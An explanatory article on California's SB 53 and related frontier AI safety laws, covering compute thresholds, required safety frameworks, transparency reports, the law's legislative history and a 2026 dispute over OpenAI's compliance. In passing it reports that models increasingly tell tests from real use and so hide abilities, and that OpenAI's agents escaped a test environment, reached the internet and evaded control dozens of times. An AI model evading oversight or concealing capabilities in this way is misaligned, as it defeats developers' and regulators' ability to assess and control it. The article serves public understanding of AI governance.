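# Catastrophic-risk rules for large frontier AI developers: required plans, transparency reports and incident reporting

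## What these rules require and where they came from

Frontier AI safety laws require the companies that build the most powerful AI models to prepare for catastrophes and disclose the dangers they find. The laws apply only above a certain scale and cover general-purpose models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. California enacted the first such law in the United States, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. New York and Illinois have followed with similar measures. The European Union's AI Act imposes comparable duties, and members of Congress proposed several federal bills in 2026.

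Three duties recur across these rules. A developer must write a plan, which California calls a frontier AI framework, setting out which abilities would make a model dangerous, how the company tests for them and what safeguards it applies. With each new model, it must publish a transparency report summarising the model's uses, limits and risk-test results. It must also tell a government body, usually in confidence, when something goes badly wrong. The term for such an event is "critical safety incident" in the American laws and "serious incident" in the European one.

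Laws set different thresholds for the harms they cover. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's archive of AI legislation). A model could contribute to such harm by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or by evading its developer's control.

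Lawmakers settled on these duties because a developer knows far more about its models than anyone outside the company does. Its staff see how a model scores on tests of whether it can help a novice make a pathogen. They use the model before customers do, and they are usually the first to learn that someone has copied its weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. The public mostly learns what the company chooses to publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 index that scored major developers on openness. They averaged 47% for information about risks, 31% for what they did to reduce those risks, and 15% for the effects of their models once in use. In a June 2024 open letter, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), current and former employees of frontier AI companies complained that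 the companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew.

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments deciding how strictly to regulate. Acting early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Reporting duties let governments gather evidence while the larger decisions stay open. However, developers can only report what they have found out, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A company may therefore honestly report that its model lacks a dangerous ability that the model actually has.

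### Training compute and the choice of whom to cover

A law of this kind has to pick out its models before anyone knows what they can do. Legislators have mostly relied on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in training a model. Language models learn from text cut into tokens, pieces somewhat shorter than a word. For each token, every parameter (another name for a weight) takes part in about two operations while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more while the training program works out how to correct it. That gives a rule of thumb:

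operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The number of operations can be estimated by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. A model with a trillion parameters (10^12) and 17 trillion training tokens (1.7 × 10^13) would take about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. A model with 170 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10^25, just over the level at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model has capabilities of the most advanced kind.

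The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for model developers include an annex on training compute. One of the Commission's examples, reproduced in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, has 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens and a total of 7.5 × 10^22, which matches the rule of thumb. Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware they used. In another of the Commission's examples, a model that took 370,000 hours of processor time on H100 chips comes to 6.5 × 10^23. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers report both estimates so that regulators can see when they differ.

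Compute is attractive mostly for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider with access to data-centre records can in principle check it. Because it tracks cost, it identifies the best-resourced companies. Models trained with more compute have also tended to perform better. Erben and colleagues consider it the best proxy available before release, but they list many ways it fails.

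Developers increasingly improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, and none of that work counts towards training compute. Training methods also keep getting more efficient, so a model below the threshold today can match one that was above it two years ago. Synthetic data makes training compute harder to count, because when one model writes the text that a second model trains on, it is unclear which model's total should include the compute used to write it. Bommasani and colleagues add that training compute does not measure how widely people use a model or what they use it for.

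Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a model is above the threshold, because many developers do not publish the figures needed to calculate training compute. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, had identified 33 models that it estimated were trained with at least 10^25 operations. It estimated the compute for some of them from their test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tried it on models with known compute. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 ranged from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations, a range that includes California's threshold.

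The number of models above any fixed compute threshold grows quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first known model above 10^26. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier, while efficiency gains let capable models fall below it. The threshold should rise if the aim is to watch the ten or twenty most advanced models, and Erben and colleagues advised the EU to move from 10^25 to 10^26 for this reason. It should fall if the aim is to catch every model with a given dangerous ability.

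California's SB 53 uses compute to identify models that might be dangerous and revenue to identify companies that can afford the compliance work. Every developer of a frontier model has some duties under the law, but only a large frontier developer, whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, has to write the plan. In the bill's findings, the legislature referred to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

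Bommasani and colleagues had good reason to caution against general measures of company size, since DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, had just built one of the most influential models in the world. A start-up with billions of dollars in investment but nothing yet to sell could train a frontier model without being required to have a plan. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a further worry that companies might deliberately stay just under one threshold or the other. The legislature partly conceded the point about small developers, stating in its findings that their models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that California may then need another law.

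### Voluntary plans and SB 1047

AI companies published these plans before the laws required them. Anthropic released one in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Under the plans, if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability, the company applies certain safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues describe how Anthropic did this in 2025. In February it warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need its ASL-3 safeguards, which are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May it added these safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The plan worked as intended, but this depended entirely on Anthropic's willingness to follow it.

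At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They jointly promised to publish frameworks of this kind, to state what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and to give trusted parties, including their home governments, more detail than the public gets. The commitments had some effect. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. But signatories faced no penalty for writing a vague framework or ignoring a good one. When the California legislature passed SB 53, it found that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently.

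The legislature had already tried to go much further. In August 2024 it passed Senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of compute to train. The bill combined three kinds of rule that later laws have mostly separated.

Disclosure rules require a company to reveal what it knows or intends. SB 1047 would have required each developer to publish its safety and security protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. It would also have required developers to notify the Attorney General of a safety incident within 72 hours.

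For outside verification, a developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, show the auditor the unredacted documents and publish a redacted copy of the findings.

Substantive safety standards set how careful a company must be, regardless of what it has written down. The bill required developers to take reasonable care to keep their models from posing unreasonable risks of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill barred the developer from releasing the model or using it internally for almost anything other than training and testing. It also required developers to be able to shut their models down.

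Each kind of rule has its own weakness. A company can satisfy a pure disclosure rule by publishing a weak plan. An auditor can then confirm that the company followed the plan, but that is of little use unless the law provides a way to judge the plan itself. A safety standard provides one, but someone must then decide which risks are unreasonable while the science of testing models is still immature. SB 1047 left that decision to the courts. The factors it gave them included whether a developer's protocol was better or worse than those of developers with comparably powerful models, so the standard would have depended partly on what the rest of the industry was doing.

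The bill would have let the Attorney General seek fines of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model at the cost threshold, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million. Industry associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reviewing a June 2024 draft, considered its requirements "not onerous" and broadly in line with what developers already claimed to do.

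Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic functions, whether or not a system was used in a high-risk setting. He accepted that safety protocols were necessary, and that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, called the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in a statement that the California State Senate published.

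Newsom's stated reasons fit poorly with what he did next. The law he signed a year later has the same 10^26 threshold, adds a revenue test that limits its heaviest duties to fewer developers, and takes no more account of the setting in which people use a model. It omits the earlier bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases, general duty of reasonable care, shutdown requirement and annual audit. Judging by the two texts, the content of the duties seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the threshold, although Newsom emphasized other reasons in his message.

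### The California Report and "trust but verify"

In the month of the veto, Newsom asked three academics what California should do instead: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Their working group published the California Report (Bommasani et al.) in June 2025. The report took no position on any particular bill. Its central principle was "trust but verify", meaning that developers should design and explain their own safety practices, because they have the expertise, and someone independent should be able to test what they say. The report based part of this case on tobacco and oil companies, whose internal research on the harms of their products did not fully reach the public.

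The working group recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices, security and pre-release testing. For verification, it recommended third-party evaluations, legal protection for outside researchers, who can face bans or lawsuits under companies' terms of service, and protection for whistleblowers, including those who report a danger that breaks no law. It also proposed a system for reporting harmful events, defined narrowly at first so that trivial reports would not bury the serious ones. For thresholds, it advised using compute, if at all, as a simple first filter, and letting officials change both the measure and the number.

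Bommasani and colleagues addressed the objection that disclosure rules might amount to "transparency washing", producing documents that change nothing. They granted that disclosure alone doesn't prevent harm or compensate anyone for it, but argued that public information gives journalists, researchers and officials something to act on, especially if the government decides beforehand how it will use what it receives. The US Constitution also constrains these rules. American courts are more willing to uphold compulsory disclosure of plain facts than of contested opinions, and a company's judgement that its model is safe enough does not fit clearly into either category.

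SB 53 cites the report in its findings and follows it closely on disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblowers. Its verification requirements are weaker. A large frontier developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but it does not have to hire an auditor. *Trust but Verify*, which Ziosi (2026) wrote with a Carnegie Endowment team under Scott Singer, defends the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy and lists stronger outside evaluation among the things California still has to build.

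## California's SB 53: the required plan and the public report

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties are in section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow its own safety rules, and must publish a report with each new model. The act lists the subjects the rules must address but lets the developer decide how strict to make them.

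### Who and what the act covers

AGORA's copy of the enacted text defines a foundation model as a general-purpose model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training compute is above the 10^26 threshold. The total includes compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material changes, so a company can cross the threshold by continuing to train a model that started below it.

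A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. The compute a developer intends to use counts, as well as the compute it has already used, so a company comes under the act when it begins a large training run, possibly months before release. When the act was signed, San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* counted only five companies that met both the compute test and the $500 million revenue test for a large frontier developer: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

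Almost every duty in the section depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. The threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, is only one part of it. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must arise from something the developer does with a frontier model, whether building, storing, using or releasing it. That activity must "materially contribute" to the harm. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

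- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form outside a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

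These conditions leave out some events that most people would call catastrophic. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to write the code for an attack that does $3 billion of damage to banks, with gang members choosing each target and approving each step. The attack falls outside the definition because people supervised the model throughout. If a model acting alone committed a hundred thousand thefts of $20,000 each, $2 billion in total, a court might well find that no single incident came near the threshold. An earlier draft, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in July 2025, would probably have covered both cases, because it included a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", and harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident.

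### The ten subjects of a framework

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The document has to describe how the developer approaches:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
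3. applying safeguards in response to those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new round of disclosure;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering, by insiders as well as outsiders;
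8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The list reasonably outlines what a careful company would consider, but it does not commit the company to any particular answer. For instance, a developer must describe how it approaches standards, but the act does not set a standard that it must meet. In its analysis of the nearly final bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that developers simply had to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks.

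Two companies could each test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but set different thresholds. One might set its threshold at enabling a biology graduate to make a known pathogen, and the other at replacing a whole team of experts. If the model can help the graduate but can't replace the team, the first company has to apply whatever safeguards its framework promises, while the second can release the model without them and still comply with the law.

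Once a large developer has written a framework, though, the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty if the developer fails to follow it. No one could do that with the voluntary plans of 2023 and 2024. The penalty also gives developers an incentive to be vague, because the legal risk falls mostly on those that make precise commitments. A promise not to release a model that exceeds a stated score without a stated safeguard can be visibly broken, while a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards is hard to break. The act has no express rule against vague commitments.

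### Changing the framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act does not define "material" or require anyone's approval for changes. A developer may loosen its rules as long as it gives a reason, and it does not have to list what it changed.

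In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much that last omission matters. Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks and tracked individual commitments through twelve revisions. For each material change, Zhu checked whether a reader of the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

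Companies published some account of eight of the revisions, which together contained 392 material changes. For 252 of those changes (64%), the account failed the test. In about half of these cases it named the commitment or the general area, and in the rest it gave no indication of the change. Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework's binding text. The companies' accounts failed to identify 70% of weakened or removed commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

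xAI's December 2025 framework allowed deployment only if the model gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. In June 2026 the company replaced that threshold with a general statement that it would judge whether each risk was acceptable. Zhu counted 44 material changes in the June revision and found no published account of any of them, but did not accuse xAI of breaking the 30-day rule.

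The exact percentages are uncertain. Zhu and several versions of Anthropic's Claude model did the coding, with no second human coder, and they disagreed most about whether an account had really announced a change. The finding that most changes weakened a commitment held up better when different models repeated the coding.

The study is also an imperfect test of SB 53. The failure rate was 60% for the three documented revisions completed before 2026 and 67% for the five completed afterwards, but eight revisions are too few to show that the law made no difference. Some of the documents studied may also not be the ones that matter legally. Since December 2025 Anthropic has kept a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose wording closely follows the act, alongside the better-known policy that Zhu traced. In the framework's changelog, Anthropic describes one set of new risk tiers as an effort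 "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". That reason would fit almost any change, and readers cannot check what changed because Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier versions.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each changed commitment and state whether it became stronger or weaker. A marked-up copy of the old text would satisfy most of this. Anthropic already publishes such copies for most revisions of its main policy, but not for the largest one, in February 2026.

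### The transparency report

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. It does not include giving a third party access mainly to test the model or help develop it.

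Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, has to publish its web address, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. None of this is about danger. A large frontier developer must add summaries of:

- the catastrophic-risk assessments that it carried out under its framework;
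- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
- the other steps it took to fulfil the framework for that model.

The difference matters most for a well-funded start-up with little revenue. If it released a model that gives novices real help in making a pathogen, its report could omit biology and still be complete.

A developer may put the required information in a system card, the long technical document that the leading companies already published with their models. In a letter of support reprinted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. The law means a company can no longer skip the report when a release is rushed or the results are embarrassing.

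A developer may publish the report when it releases the model, so outsiders are not guaranteed a chance to read the results before customers start using the model. No official can delay a release over results that look bad. A model that the company uses only internally needs no public report, since the company sends its summaries of internal-use risk to Cal OES in confidence.

### Redactions and false statements

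Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The act gives the state no routine right to see that full text. As San Francisco Public Press pointed out, SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General access to unredacted plans. Under SB 53, the redacted passages will still exist if the Attorney General sues, but someone has to suspect a problem first. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations thought even this went too far. They argued that a law should not demand sensitive information and then make companies justify leaving it out.

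The ban on false statements is in some ways the strongest part of the section. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it is carrying out or complying with its framework. These bans are not limited to the required documents, so on their face they also cover blog posts, interviews and testimony to a legislature.

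The act makes an exception for a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A developer has to meet both conditions. If it tested a model carefully, reported that the model could not help with weapons and later turned out to be wrong, the exception should protect it. A company that sincerely believed the same thing but had barely tested the model would have more trouble showing that its statement was reasonable. The first ban also covers smaller frontier developers, but the act's penalties apply only to large ones.

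### What the legislature took out in 2025

SB 53 was a stricter bill for most of the summer of 2025. On 9 July Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that it would become a transparency law for the largest AI companies. A week later he accepted amendments from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, most of which made the bill tougher. One of them lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50, and that change survived, but later amendments on 29 August and 5 September removed many of the others.

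| Subject | Bill as the committee amended it in July | Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must write a plan | Developers above the compute threshold with over $100 million in revenue | Same compute threshold, over $500 million in revenue |
| Level of detail | "Specific detail" | A description of how the developer "approaches" each subject |
| Capability thresholds | The thresholds, and the action the developer will take at each | How the developer defines and assesses thresholds and applies safeguards |
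| Repeatable tests | How far outsiders could reproduce the developer's assessments | No requirement |
| Report with each model | Results, why the evidence supports them, reasons for release and limits of the tests | Summaries of the assessments and results |
| Outside testers | How much access they had, whether they were independent and what they could disclose | The extent of their involvement |
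| Internal-use risk assessments | Published | Summaries to Cal OES in confidence |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| False statements | Banned | Banned, with the good-faith exception |
| Updating who is covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

The changes did more damage together than any one of them did alone, though the loss of the audit attracted the most attention. To prevent vague plans, the July version of the bill would have required a developer to write in specific detail and state what it would do at each threshold. From 2030, an auditor would have reported whether the developer had followed its plan and identified any passages too unclear to assess. The final act still requires developers to follow their plans, but it dropped the provisions that would have made compliance easy to check.

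The committee had argued in July that companies should not assess themselves, just as students should not grade their own exams. It acknowledged that there were few qualified AI auditors and no agreed standards, so it set the start date more than four years away. That long delay was a reasonable compromise. The objection to the audit was that no auditing industry existed, but removing the requirement altogether also removed a reason to build one.

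Some of the changes strengthened the bill. The final text added the words "comply with" to the duty to implement the framework, along with an annual review and the subject of internal governance. It also brought back developers with less revenue, whom the July amendments had excluded, but gave them lighter duties, such as a shorter transparency report.

It is unclear who asked for the individual edits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the narrowing as a response to the opposition's concerns. Wiener's communications director told San Francisco Public Press that the talks had involved the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, but the senator's staff would not discuss particular lines. The concessions didn't satisfy the main trade groups, which still wanted the bill to focus on a model's risk instead of its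 developer's size. They also wanted it to state that a developer is not responsible for a model that an unrelated company has substantially modified. The Assembly passed the bill by 57 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate passed it by 29 to 8 the next day.

### Disclosure without a minimum standard

The Office of the Governor of California described the law as "commonsense guardrails" in its signing announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025). Newsom has also said that the bill "does a little, not enough". People who have studied the law mostly agree that it demands little, but disagree about whether that is a fault.

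Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends requiring disclosure rather than setting detailed technical rules. Experts have not agreed on how to define or measure dangerous behaviour in a model, it argues, so a detailed rule written now would probably be wrong and would discourage companies from trying other methods. Disclosure leaves companies free to experiment and gives legislators the facts to write a better rule later. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, made a similar case to San Francisco Public Press, calling the law "evidence-generating policy" for a technology whose harms are still uncertain.

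Two studies already offer some evidence that published plans are useful in this way. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. They argue that such comparisons show companies what their competitors have managed to do and show regulators where the gaps are. Zhu's study of revisions also depended on public documents. But most of the documents in both studies predate the law, so the studies are better evidence that publishing plans is useful than that requiring publication is.

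Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* is much harsher, concluding that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". It rates the act against ten principles of AI governance. Security, transparency and cooperation receive "partial", the highest rating it gives. Five others, including safety, accountability and governance, are rated "vague", and the remaining two "absent".

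That score is low partly because it counts two absences in areas SB 53 was never meant to regulate, the handling of training data and explainability (whether people can understand how a model reaches its outputs). "Intentions" is also too dismissive, because a transparency report has to include test results as well as plans. But the main criticism is right, because the company runs the tests, chooses what to summarise and judges its own compliance, and the act doesn't require anyone outside the company to confirm any of it.

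Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, calls SB 53 "a good first step for transparency" but a poor model for a federal law. Its sharpest point is that, under the act, a company could discover a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market and do nothing about it. The act does not itself require a response, but it does require the company to comply with its own framework, so any promise there to deal with such a risk is legally binding. The protection therefore depends on what the framework promises, which the company can change by publishing a new version and giving a reason.

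ARI probably overstates the case when it also claims that a company could lawfully publish a framework admitting that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. The act defines a framework as "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a court could decide that a page saying the company has no protocols doesn't qualify. A court would find it much harder to reject a thin framework that covered all ten subjects in a sentence or two each, so any minimum standard the act sets is very low.

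Anthropic's letter supporting the law warned that, without a legal requirement, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with one another. SB 53 stops a large developer from abandoning its framework altogether, but several developers could still weaken theirs in turn, each citing the others. The law would make those changes public, though Zhu's results suggest that a reader would have to compare the versions line by line to notice them.

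Both sides say that standards should follow from evidence, but they disagree about who should write them and when. ARI wants a federal agency that can turn the companies' best commitments into minimum requirements, which would partly answer the objection that nobody yet knows what to require. Reason Foundation would wait for the reports first. It concedes that the reports could become a formality, and that legislators may then turn to stricter regulation.

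Waiting makes sense only if someone studies the reports. SB 53 directs Cal OES to review incident reports but does not direct any agency to read the frameworks or transparency reports. The Department of Technology comes closest, since it must consider recent evidence every year, but its task is to advise on which models and developers the act should cover. ARI expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

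## OpenAI's 2026 models and the dispute over whether it followed its own plan

The duty to follow a published plan faced its first public test within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to the group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, it was the first model to receive a "High" rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, attached special safeguards to that rating. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, according to Fortune (2026). Midas said that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before releasing the model.

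OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to a model that could also work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not been shown to do. It conceded to Fortune that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. The company thus interpreted its own rule in the same document in which it relied on that interpretation. SB 53 does not assign any agency to interpret frameworks, so only a court could have overruled OpenAI's reading.

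### The missing risk tiers

On 28 May OpenAI (2026) announced a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators. It covers both SB 53 and the code of practice under the EU AI Act, and in it OpenAI names the policy as its frontier AI framework for California. The policy deals with four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation, such as election interference; and loss of control.

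OpenAI grades models from Tier 1 to Tier 3. For loss-of-control risk, a Tier 1 model can finish complex tasks but falls short of human experts. A Tier 2 model roughly matches an expert and can reliably evade detection by a variety of tests. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably rule out an escape from human control.

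OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project alleged the company had broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026. According to Forlini, none of the three system cards mentioned the tiers or had a section for any of the four categories. Midas emphasized loss of control. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet.

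OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level, but neither its statement to Fortune nor these assessments explain why the tiers were missing.

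The newer framework's wording gives OpenAI more discretion than the news coverage suggested. OpenAI committed to estimating risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and did not expressly promise to publish them, whereas Forlini describes a commitment to assign every new model a tier in each category. OpenAI set no tiers for manipulation, which it considers too new a field, and called the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", except those for the risk of AI improving itself.

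Other passages have no such escape clause. OpenAI stated that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, reviews the tiers when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, and publishes details of its assessments when a model launches. SB 53 also requires a public summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment under the framework. OpenAI should therefore have published a summary if it assessed loss of control for these models, and it departed from its stated practice if it did not. It could argue that tests elsewhere in the system cards amounted to such an assessment under another name, or that using the tiers was not practicable, but it made neither argument in the statements that Forlini quoted.

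The allegation is weakest on manipulation, which has no tiers and is not part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. On cyber offence, the problem seems to be mostly labelling, because Astra's public "critical" rating closely resembles Tier 3. The serious part of the allegation concerns loss of control, for which Midas says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment. OpenAI's definition of loss of control repeats much of SB 53's language about models that evade control or commit crimes.

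The new framework would also make a dispute like February's harder for critics to win. The Preparedness Framework tied a particular rating to particular safeguards, which gave Midas a specific requirement to check. In the newer document, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards but doesn't list any by tier. It commits to withholding a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, without defining "acceptable".

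### Penalties and the Attorney General

A large frontier developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies to missing documents, unreported incidents and prohibited false statements. The text in AGORA does not explain how to count violations, so a court might count one for each of the three OpenAI releases or one for each missing assessment. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

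Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so The Midas Project can complain publicly but cannot take OpenAI to court for it. The penalty is also the only remedy the act provides for breaking a framework. The act has no provision for ordering a company to carry out a missing assessment or withdraw a model.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has since acted against OpenAI, but over its loss of control of AI agents during testing. In September his office opened a formal investigation into the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It served a subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

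Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. Some of the allegations would still fit SB 53 well, including that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. An OpenAI spokesperson told Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

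The older laws let Bonta seek a court order to stop the risky testing, which SB 53 does not. Barmann reports that he is asking for both an order and money. The Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that are unlawful under other statutes, so in principle he could use a breach of SB 53 to support a claim under that law.

On 12 November four organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the same law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for court orders rather than penalties. The groups want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

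Without an independent audit, no one can enforce the law until someone notices a breach. Midas could spot the missing tiers because the documents that should have included them were public. If OpenAI had tested its models carelessly and assigned them all Tier 1, the system cards would have looked complete. An investigator can subpoena records that aren't public. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But he also alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

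### Whistleblowers

Employees can see much of what an auditor would see, and SB 53 protects some who speak up. The protection covers those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", in practice mostly safety and security staff. A frontier developer may not stop them from reporting, or punish them for reporting, a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. They must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and must report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with power to investigate.

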